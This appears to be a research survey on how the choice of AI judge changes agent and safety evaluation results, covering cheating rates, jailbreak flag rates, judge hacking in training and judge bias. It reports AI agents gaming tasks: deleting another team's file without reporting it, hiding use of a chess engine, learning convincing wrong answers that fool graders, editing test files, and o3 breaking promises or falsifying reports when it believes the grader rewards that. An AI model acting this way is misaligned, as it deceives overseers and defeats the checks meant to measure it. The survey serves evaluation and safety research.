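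The definition of cheating leaves room for disagreement. Faisal describes three kinds: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Judges might disagree on whether this was cheating or carelessness.

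Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so if they count equally, reclassifying one scenario can move a model's rate by up to four percentage points, more than enough to swap GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. But to close the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a new judge would have to completely reverse the verdicts on at least 16 scenarios for one model and not for the other. A different judge is therefore much less likely to erase the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking than to change the order at the top.

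Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also defines cheating broadly, as any shortcut to the goal that falls outside a task's scope or breaks its explicit rules, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In 475 cybersecurity runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol is only about 0.7 standard errors, so their order could easily be chance. By calling an action cheating, AISI does not necessarily mean that the model intended to deceive anyone.

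Sometimes the instructions are too vague to establish whether an agent cheated. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that he was evaluating "your ability to play chess" and made a chess engine available to it. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. A strict judge could flag every game as cheating, but a permissive one could argue that an agent trained to use tools may count them as part of its ability. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the agent's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five games.

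Even with a clear definition of cheating, a judge can overlook it in a long transcript. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a Meta test in which language models had to find the exact commands where a research agent cheated. The 169 transcripts averaged 264 commands each, typically with only one cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. Some models flagged many legitimate commands, and others missed many real cheats. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run contains cheating, so verdicts on whole runs may be more accurate than these scores suggest.

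Human review is expensive, and evaluators often limit it to runs that look suspicious. METR (2025) published agent transcripts that included 8,229 runs presumed benign, which nobody had reviewed by hand. Based on a reviewed sample, METR expected about 6% of these runs, or nearly 500, to be mislabeled, though not all of them would involve cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

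### The strict rule, or both?

The case for the strict rule is that a benchmark score should predict how well an agent will do real work. An agent won't have a leaked answer when a customer needs a new program, and the lookup-table compiler is useless for any program outside its table. AISI warns that cheating can make evaluations overstate what a model can do and could mislead users when success is hard to verify. Also, if a task forbids a method, avoiding that method is part of the task.

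But the strict rule can understate ability, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. That error matters in a safety evaluation, which may be meant to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. The strict rule also penalises only detected cheating, so an agent that hides its cheating well will score higher than an equally capable agent that cheats openly. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

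Reporting both scores shows how much the result depends on the rule. If the evaluator has caught all the cheating, an agent's honest success rate lies between its strict and permissive scores. A's lead over B then holds for any choice of $q$ if A's strict score is higher than B's permissive score. But the range can be too wide to support a decision, as it was for Sol, and a reader may remember only the higher score.

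For most purposes, the strict score is the better headline figure, with the permissive score and the cheating rate reported beside it. NIST, the US standards agency, has called for shared methods of finding and preventing cheating, which would make these figures easier to compare. When the two scores are far apart, closing the loophole and running the agent again is the most informative step, because it measures $q$ instead of assuming it. Hoang's chess test did roughly this by changing the instructions. Astra had won 19 games and drawn one with the engine but lost all five without it, so the strict rule's assumption was right in that case.

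## How far do safety flag rates depend on the judge?

A cheating rate is one kind of flag rate, and safety tests produce another, the share of responses or episodes that a judge flags as harmful. A typical test sends a model several hundred requests that it should refuse, and the judge marks each response as harmful or harmless. Many tests also try to get around the model's safeguards (jailbreaking), and the flag rate is then called the *attack success rate*. Researchers use this number to rank models by safety, defences by how much they lower it, and jailbreaking methods by how much they raise it.

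Flag rates can also determine published grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* compares each model with a reference system. A model gets "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, "Fair" above 1.5 times, "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5 times, and "Very Good" below half. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. One automated evaluator, which MLCommons built by combining several open safety models, identifies the violating responses.

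### Four judges, four flag rates

Some safety judges are dedicated classifiers, trained only to label responses as harmful or harmless, while others are general language models given written instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared one dedicated classifier with three general models on 596 responses from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct.

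In the table, recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The last three columns follow from Gao's figures, which imply that about 270 of the 596 responses were harmful. The final column applies each judge's error rates to a hypothetical model that responds harmfully 20% of the time.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Harmless responses flagged | Flag rate on the 596 | Flag rate of the 20% model |
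|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 13% | 36% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 0.9% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 0.6% | 3% | 2% |

The same model could therefore have a published flag rate of 2% or 32%, depending on the judge. Phi's flag rate is closest to the true rate, but only because its errors partly cancel. It misses some harmful responses, which lowers the rate by 7 percentage points, and flags some harmless ones, which raises it by 10.

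Gao concludes that the two families fail in opposite ways, with the classifier flagging too much and the general models missing harm. Phi doesn't fit this pattern well, since it flags almost as many harmless responses as the classifier does. One classifier is also too few to show that dedicated classifiers generally over-flag. However, *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) rejected another classifier, WildGuard, because it flagged responses that restated a harmful topic without completing the harmful task.

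The very low recall figures probably don't apply to stronger judges. Gao's three general models were small, compressed to run on a single free graphics chip, and given untuned instructions, while the classifier had the advantage of a dataset built to validate it. In *Blind, Not Weak*, GPT-5-mini missed 23% of the responses that humans labeled harmful and flagged 5% of those they labeled harmless. At those rates, the model with 20% harmful responses would have a flag rate of about 19%.

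With agents, evaluators can also choose between a judge that reads the whole episode and a program that checks the recorded actions. In *COPEX* (2026), a test of agents that use outside tools, a language-model judge flagged all four models more often than fixed checks did on the same six attacks. The judge may have flagged harmless episodes, or the checks may have missed harm that took an unexpected form.

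### Rewording the instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and changed only its instructions. The judge read six models' saved responses to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, unlike the deliberately strict and lenient rubrics in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*

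The stricter wordings raised some models' flag rates more than others'. DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. The wording also changed how some models ranked against each other. GLM-5 was flagged more often than Claude Sonnet under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and less often under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

The models' order mostly held. On average, changing the wording changed the order of roughly one of the 15 pairs of models, or about two pairs when the judge model varied as well. DeepSeek had the highest flag rate under all 12 wordings. Zhang also describes MiniMax M2's rank as the safest model as stable, but this is doubtful because MiniMax and GPT-4.1 changed places between wordings about half the time when Zhang resampled the requests.

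A grade based on ratios could change a lot with the wording. If GPT-4.1 were the reference system on MLCommons' scale, Claude Sonnet would have about 1.5 times as many violations under one wording, on the border between "Good" and "Fair". Under another, it would have 4.2 times as many, which is "Poor".

Copyright requests account for much of this sensitivity. The share the judge flagged varied by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. People could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the shared definition of harm may not settle such cases. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which wording is most accurate.

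### Errors that depend on the model being tested

A judge that makes the same errors on every model preserves their order in expectation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that safety judges don't meet this condition. The study collected responses from four open-weight models to 100 HarmBench requests, using five testing methods. A first judge selected the responses it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful by the human labels. (The paper attaches 78% to this count and 22% to the harmless ones, the wrong way round.)

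Four other safety judges then graded a set of 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy was between 53% and 57%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. It also varied with what they were judging:

- **The model.** On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and as high as 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.
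- **The testing method.** On Llama's responses, a judge called JailJudge had between a 48% and a 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one. No choice of cut-off can repair scores that separate the two so poorly.
- **The topic.** Average accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge.

The HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's study. Its accuracy was lower in Schwinn and colleagues' study, probably mainly because they tested only responses that another judge had already flagged. That leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so accuracy on all of a model's responses would be much higher. But the contested responses still matter, because they determine how much of a flag rate reflects responses that are actually harmful.

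On a set that is half harmful, accuracy gives the value of $t-f$ directly, where $t$ is now the share of harmful responses flagged and $f$ the share of harmless ones:

$$t-f = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

For the HarmBench classifier, this is −0.10 on Llama's responses and 0.16 on Gemma's. These figures are rough because the set averages about 137 responses for each combination of model and method, so the gap between the two accuracies is only about two standard errors. If the difference is real, it could reverse a ranking.

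The study found that the testing method with the highest attack success rate on Gemma-3-1B had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That method collects many responses to each request and counts a success if the judge flags any of them, so a false flag on any one response counts as a success. If a judge has a 2% chance of flagging each harmless response, independently of the others, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one out of 50.

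The corrected order is uncertain too. Multiplying by precision doesn't account for harmful responses that the first judge missed, and nobody labelled the responses it passed. The correction may also be too large for requests with several flagged responses, since only one of them has to be harmful for the request to count.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, so their agreement was not good evidence that they were right.

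*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that a judge agreed least with people on the models it flagged most. Across 12 models, the correlation between flag rate and agreement was −0.96. Agreement was lowest for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that gave incoherent replies 31.1% of the time. The models with the most flags were also small, so model size may explain the pattern. Each agreement figure is based on only about 80 replies.

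### When can two flag rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a flag rate on a few hundred test requests as an estimate of how often a model would respond harmfully to a wider class of requests. They give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison.

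*Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison that gave one jailbreaking method a rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, and the second had one. If a model responds harmfully to a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 independent attempts is

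$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$$

Even a perfect judge would not make the two rates comparable.

*Measurement validity* means that the test measures those probabilities accurately. The test requests must be ones that a model should refuse, but some aren't. One published set of "harmful" requests includes "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

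Validity also depends on the judge, and equal accuracy on two systems does not guarantee a valid comparison. In one published example, two systems each respond harmfully half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| System | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Measured flag rate |
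|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The judge is stricter with B, so B looks 14 points more harmful than A. If these error rates stayed the same, A's true harm rate would have to be more than 23 points higher than B's for the judge to rank A as more harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues also point to earlier published results in which two judges ranked the same models in opposite order. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. Haiku's rate was 40 points higher under the ChatGPT judge and Sonnet's was four points lower, so neither judge was consistently stricter. The figures don't show which ranking is correct, but if both judges were meant to detect the same behaviour, at least one was badly wrong about Haiku.

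### What a shared judge secures

Everyone could use the same judge with the same instructions and cut-off. Developers then couldn't improve their scores by picking a lenient judge, other researchers could check the results, and a change in one model's score couldn't come from a change of judge.

Large differences between models may survive even a poor choice of judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested three small models on 50 requests with eight jailbreaking methods. One judge only looked for refusal phrases, another was a trained classifier, and the third was Qwen3-30B with a detailed rubric. Averaging the published results over the eight methods gives these flag rates:

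| Model | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

The choice among the three judges changes the ranking of the jailbreaking methods but not of the models. One family of methods ranked first with the refusal-phrase check (96.0%) and the classifier (62.7%), but last with Qwen3-30B (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the responses this family produced and found that 31 only restated the request. The refusal-phrase check counts such responses as harmful because they contain no refusal phrase. If everyone had used that check, the results would have been reproducible, but the family would still have owed much of its score to responses like these.

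Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, but rarely made this error with other models. Sharing a judge would therefore put Claude 2.1 at a disadvantage. Defences can cause the same problem by changing how a model writes. Schwinn and colleagues warn that a judge may be less accurate when a defence makes a model respond to unsafe requests with garbled text.

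Standardising other parts of a test can hide a judge's errors. HarmBench fixes the length of responses because attack success rates fall as responses get longer. But adding text to the end of a harmful response would rarely make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's accuracy changes with length. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and jailbreaking method.

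They also argue that a valid comparison doesn't always require the same judge. A test of toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs one definition of toxicity but may need different judges for English and French.

### When harm is rare

Jailbreaking tests provoke harmful responses on purpose, so harm is fairly common in them. An agent doing ordinary work may cause harm much less often, and false flags can then outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes are harmful, and a judge flags all of them but also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones. That adds 198 false flags, so about two thirds of the judge's flags are false.

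*StepShield* (2026) gives a similar example for agents that break their instructions. Its best judge caught 95.4% of these rogue episodes and falsely flagged 5.6% of the others. Because only 8.1% of the episodes were rogue, about 40% of the judge's alerts were false. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict unethical actions. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct when 8% of cases are unethical. A monitor that catches exactly 75% can meet that standard only if it flags fewer than about 3% of the harmless cases.

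Small differences in false-flag rates can also reverse a ranking when harm is rare. Suppose agent A causes harm in 1% of episodes and agent B in 2%, and the judge flags every harmful episode. If it also flags 3% of A's harmless episodes and 1% of B's, the total flag rate is about 4.0% for A and 3.0% for B, so B looks safer even though it causes harm twice as often.

An evaluator that falsely flags two models at the same rate still shrinks the ratio between their measured violation rates. This matters for grades like those of MLCommons, which compare a model with a reference system. If a model violates the rules in 4% of responses and the reference system does so in 1%, the model should be graded "Poor". If the evaluator catches every violation but also falsely flags 2% of the other responses, the measured rates would be 5.9% and 3.0%, a ratio of about two, and the model would be graded "Fair".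 With that evaluator, even a model that never broke a rule would have a flag rate 20 times the limit for the top grade, unless people checked the flagged responses.

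## Which agents are most fragile to the choice of judge?

An agent is fragile if changing the judge moves its score much more than its rivals' scores. The best evidence comes from models trained on a judge's scores, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. Most of these experiments used single answers, not long episodes, so the effects may differ in size for agents.

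### Training against a judge

Developers use language-model judges to train models as well as test them. The model being trained writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge passes some wrong answers, the model can learn to write more like them.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems, using a judge's confidence that a solution was right as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and the training favoured those that scored above the average for their problem. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge, most of them two to four times, and each run lasted at least 150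 steps.

The table shows the smaller model's results with seven judges. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that the judge passed 80% of correct solutions at the start. The last two columns show results on 200 test problems at the start and at step 150.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed at the start | Wrong answers passed in steps 101–150 | Test answers passed | Test answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
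| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

After training with the smallest OLMo judge, the model gave answers that the judge accepted on every test problem, though almost none were correct. The judge therefore ranks the trained version far above the untrained one, while a program that checks the answers ranks it far below.

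The wrong solutions that the judge passed are fluent and ordinary, and the graded model did not find a special phrase that makes the judge say "yes". A language model sorted 220 of these solutions by their first error and found a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed, the graded model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds them up to 31 instead of 41.

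More capable judges were harder to fool. Wang measured capability before training started, as the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, capability had a correlation of −0.69 with how far the model eventually fooled the judge. The larger judge in each family was also harder to fool, but size is a poor guide across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

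Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance count against the competing theory that the gap in ability between the judge and the model matters more than the judge's own ability. In one, the pair with the wider gap should have resisted for longer under this theory, but its model was halfway to fooling the judge after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other pair. Still, 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it graded.

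### Do the learned mistakes fool other judges?

A policy's score drops under a new judge if its mistakes suit only the old one. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and gave them to Llama-3.2-3B, which had played no part in that training. The measure is

$$h = \frac{f_{\text{after}} - f_{\text{before}}}{1 - f_{\text{before}}}$$

where $f$ is the false-pass rate. It is 0 if training made the mistakes no more convincing to the new judge and 1 if that judge now passes all of them.

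Mistakes learned against the smallest Qwen judge barely transferred to the Llama judge, with $h$ at 0.05 for the smaller model and −0.18 for the larger one. The Llama judge already passed about half of the models' wrong answers before training, so an $h$ near zero doesn't mean that it rejected these mistakes. If it also passes 80% of correct answers, the smaller model's pass rate would fall from 100% with the judge it was trained against to roughly 50% with Llama, which is below the 60% that Llama gave the untrained version.

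Mistakes learned against the two larger Qwen judges transferred better, with $h$ between 0.07 and 0.36. The upper figures are a little too high because the answer checker misread some correct answers to the 7-billion-parameter judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found much stronger transfer. A single model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers and judged them, in a format that left it little room to reason. Training raised its pass rate from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other judges grade the same answers. The last column shows $t-f$, the judge's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

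| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before and after training | $t-f$, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On Wang's measure, Zhou's Llama judge scores 0.17, well inside Wang's range for the larger Qwen judges, while Gemma scores 0.65. Whether learned mistakes transfer therefore depends a good deal on the choice of second judge, and Wang tried only a Llama model.

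This also means that a bad policy can keep its high score under a new judge. Gemma would also give Zhou's model a high score. Changing how the judge worked exposed the problem. The judge still passed 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. At that rate, a policy with 20% accuracy could score at most about 21%.

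### When the training judge made little difference

In other experiments, training with different judges produced much the same policy each time. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended questions. Its method rewrites each question as a specific scenario and writes a checklist for it, and the judge marks each item as met or not. The study repeated the training with three judges, then used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score all the resulting policies on two sets of difficult prompts from Arena-Hard and on a legal reasoning test.

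| Training judge | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy trained with Sonnet as its judge was also tested with Sonnet, but it still came last or joint last of the three policies. The judges' strictness didn't matter much either, although Sonnet was stricter than Qwen3-235B. On 100 verdicts that people checked, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 16 items and wrongly failed one, while Sonnet wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18.

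The checklists probably explain much of the contrast with Wang's results. A checklist item might require the answer to say that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, so the judge only has to look for that statement. Wang's judges had to work out for themselves whether a solution was right, so a convincing mistake could more easily pass. The policies were also larger, and training lasted only 60 steps.

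Sonnet gave similar scores to the policies produced by the three teachers. Because only Sonnet scored them, the experiment can't show whether they would keep those scores under another judge.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the results on four tests. They also varied how the judge gave its verdict, for example by comparing true-or-false answers for each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10.

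In that comparison, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored higher in 15 of 16 matched pairs, but never by more than 0.034 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Some of this advantage could arise because the examiner is a larger model from the same series as GPT-OSS-20B. The gap between the two Qwen models was much bigger. The newer one beat the older one on all four tests, whichever judge had trained them and whether that judge gave ratings or true-or-false verdicts. Their ranking therefore didn't depend on the choice of training judge, though nobody tested it with a second examiner.

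Less accurate judgments sometimes produced better policies. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings distinguish between answers that would both get "true", which gives training more information. Ratings were also steadier in most settings when the judge's instructions changed between conservative, neutral and permissive, although that test covered judgments of fixed answers, not rankings.

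### Learning what the grader wants

A model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, rather than learn particular mistakes that the grader will pass. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

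The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents describe how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

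They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
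|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot is less honest than the other in the first column but more honest in the second. Each figure comes from about 300 episodes, so sampling error probably doesn't explain either gap. The belief also affected the late snapshot much more in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report. Averaged over 14 tests on harmless matters of coding style, the grader's influence relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little.

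Rescoring saved episodes can't reveal this kind of fragility, because the episodes already reflect whatever grader the agent expected, and a new judge can change only their scores. A researcher would have to let the agent learn about the new judge and run it again. A grader that the agent knows about can therefore affect an episode in much the same way as a judge inside the environment.

The evidence comes from one training run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended belief. The researchers changed the model's beliefs about a grader but not the grader itself, so it is unknown how much an agent would adapt to an ordinary difference in strictness.

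### Resemblance to the judge

An agent may also gain or lose because a judge likes its style or its maker. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, looked for such biases in 48 judges, each of which scored 63 chat systems on 500 prompts. They compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A judge's bias towards system $A$ is

$$B_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(W^{J}_{A,k} - W^{H}_{A,k}\right)$$

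where $W^{J}_{A,k}$ is how often $A$ beats opponent $k$ according to the judge, and $W^{H}_{A,k}$ is how often it does so according to people. Many judges exaggerate the lead of strong systems over weak ones, so Gera and colleagues adjusted for this before comparing biases.

Most of the judges favoured Athene-70B, often enough to rank it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Some judges favoured the system built on their own model, but not consistently.

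Fragile systems, however, are the ones on which judges disagree. A system that almost every judge overrates is not fragile, because its score stays wrong when the judge changes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives figures that distinguish the two cases. Five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. The table shows how far each judge's scores for a company's systems differ from the human scores, in points out of 100, with a tie worth 50. The last row is the difference between the highest and lowest figures in each column.

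| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
| Range | 35.5 | 26.9 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 |

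Anthropic's systems are the most fragile. Compared with how they do with human voters, they gain 24.5 points with one judge and lose 11.0 with another. One of the judges, Luna, ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it unusual, but Anthropic's range is still the widest without it, at 21.1 points. Mistral's system does worse with every judge than with human voters, but by a similar amount each time.

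The effect on rankings was large. People ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. The judges' rank correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 for Luna to 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite. The human ranking is not necessarily right, because each contest has only one vote and votes reflect taste as well as quality.

Sharing a maker with an agent is a poor predictor of whether a judge will favour it. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems, Haiku disfavoured its own company's, and Luna strongly favoured a competitor's. The preference for Claude agents that Bodhwani and colleagues found in one Claude judge may not extend to other Claude judges. Writing style could matter more. A 2026 paper on judging biases, also titled *Judging the Judges*, warns that judges' stylistic preferences may disadvantage models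 trained on text with less Markdown formatting.

### Scores close to the cut-off

Some agents are fragile for a reason that has nothing to do with their training or style. If a new judge takes $\delta$ off every score and the cut-off stays at $\tau$, an agent's pass rate falls by

$$P(\tau < X \le \tau+\delta)$$

which is the share of its episodes that had passed by no more than $\delta$. Suppose agent A passes 60% of its episodes, half of them narrowly, and agent B passes 50%, a tenth of them narrowly. A slightly stricter judge that fails all the narrow passes would leave A with 30% and B with 45%.

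Narrow passes can be common, as in EverydayBench, where most passes disappeared at the higher cut-off. But that result combines all the agents, so it doesn't show whether some had more narrow passes than others, which a reversal in ranking requires. An agent's pass rate can also change a lot without changing the winner. In the customer-support study, GPT-5.4's pass rate varied widely across the five judges, but it came first with all of them.

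### Failures that look like successes

If two agents fail equally often, the one that seems to have finished when it fails can be more fragile to the choice of judge than the one that fails visibly. The effect could be large, since *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that models differ widely in how often they falsely claim success, and Im found that judges differ widely in how many forbidden database changes they pass. But neither study ranked a range of agents by their hidden failures and then changed the judge, so it is unclear how often changing the judge reverses real rankings.

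An agent can acquire such failures without training. Developers often have a model write many answers and keep the one a judge scores highest. This selects for convincing mistakes as well as correct answers. Zhou found the same growing gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth when selecting code and competition maths solutions this way.

### Is learning the cause?

Both maths studies included a control in which the reward came from the correct answers instead of a judge. In Zhou's control, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's scores did not become inflated. In Wang's, the larger model gained 5.4 points in accuracy. The smaller one made no clear gain, but it still solved 32% of the test problems at step 150, compared with 2% and 9% after training with the two weakest judges. The same learning method can therefore produce a fragile policy or a sound one, depending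 on the reward.

Learning from a single judge isn't quite the cause either. Zhou also rewarded answers only if judges from three model families all accepted them, but the problem remained because the judges tended to pass the same plausible mistakes. QUBRIC used one judge at a time without obvious harm.

A model trained on rewards from a program can still be sensitive to a grader's preferences if it can tamper with the reward. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the test files. On one choice of coding style, switching the grader's supposed preference changed the model's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

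Hand-written policies can be fragile too. Kabgere's citizenship rule, which does not learn, falls from first to second place as audits become more frequent. LegalSim tested learned, prompted and hand-written policies before the same two judges, and the only two reported to change places, PPO and the bandit, are both learned. But that reversal could be chance, and neither policy learned from a judge's grades, so it is weak evidence that learned policies are more fragile than the others.

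## How can one test whether a conclusion survives a change of judge?

Different conclusions need different amounts of testing. "Agent A is better than agent B" compares one pair, while a full ranking of ten agents involves 45 such comparisons. A release decision may involve no comparison between agents, only a threshold such as passing half of the episodes. Researchers should write down the claim before they see a second judge's results. If they look through 45 pairs afterwards, they will probably find some that switched order by chance.

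For a judge that grades finished episodes, the rest of the test has six steps:

1. Save every episode, along with the judge's raw scores.
2. Run the same judge on the same episodes several times to see how often it contradicts itself.
3. Grade the episodes again with judges from other model families.
4. Recompute the results at a range of cut-offs.
5. Grade the episodes with a stricter rubric, a more lenient one and a reworded one that means the same.
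6. Report how each pair's gap changes, with an interval.

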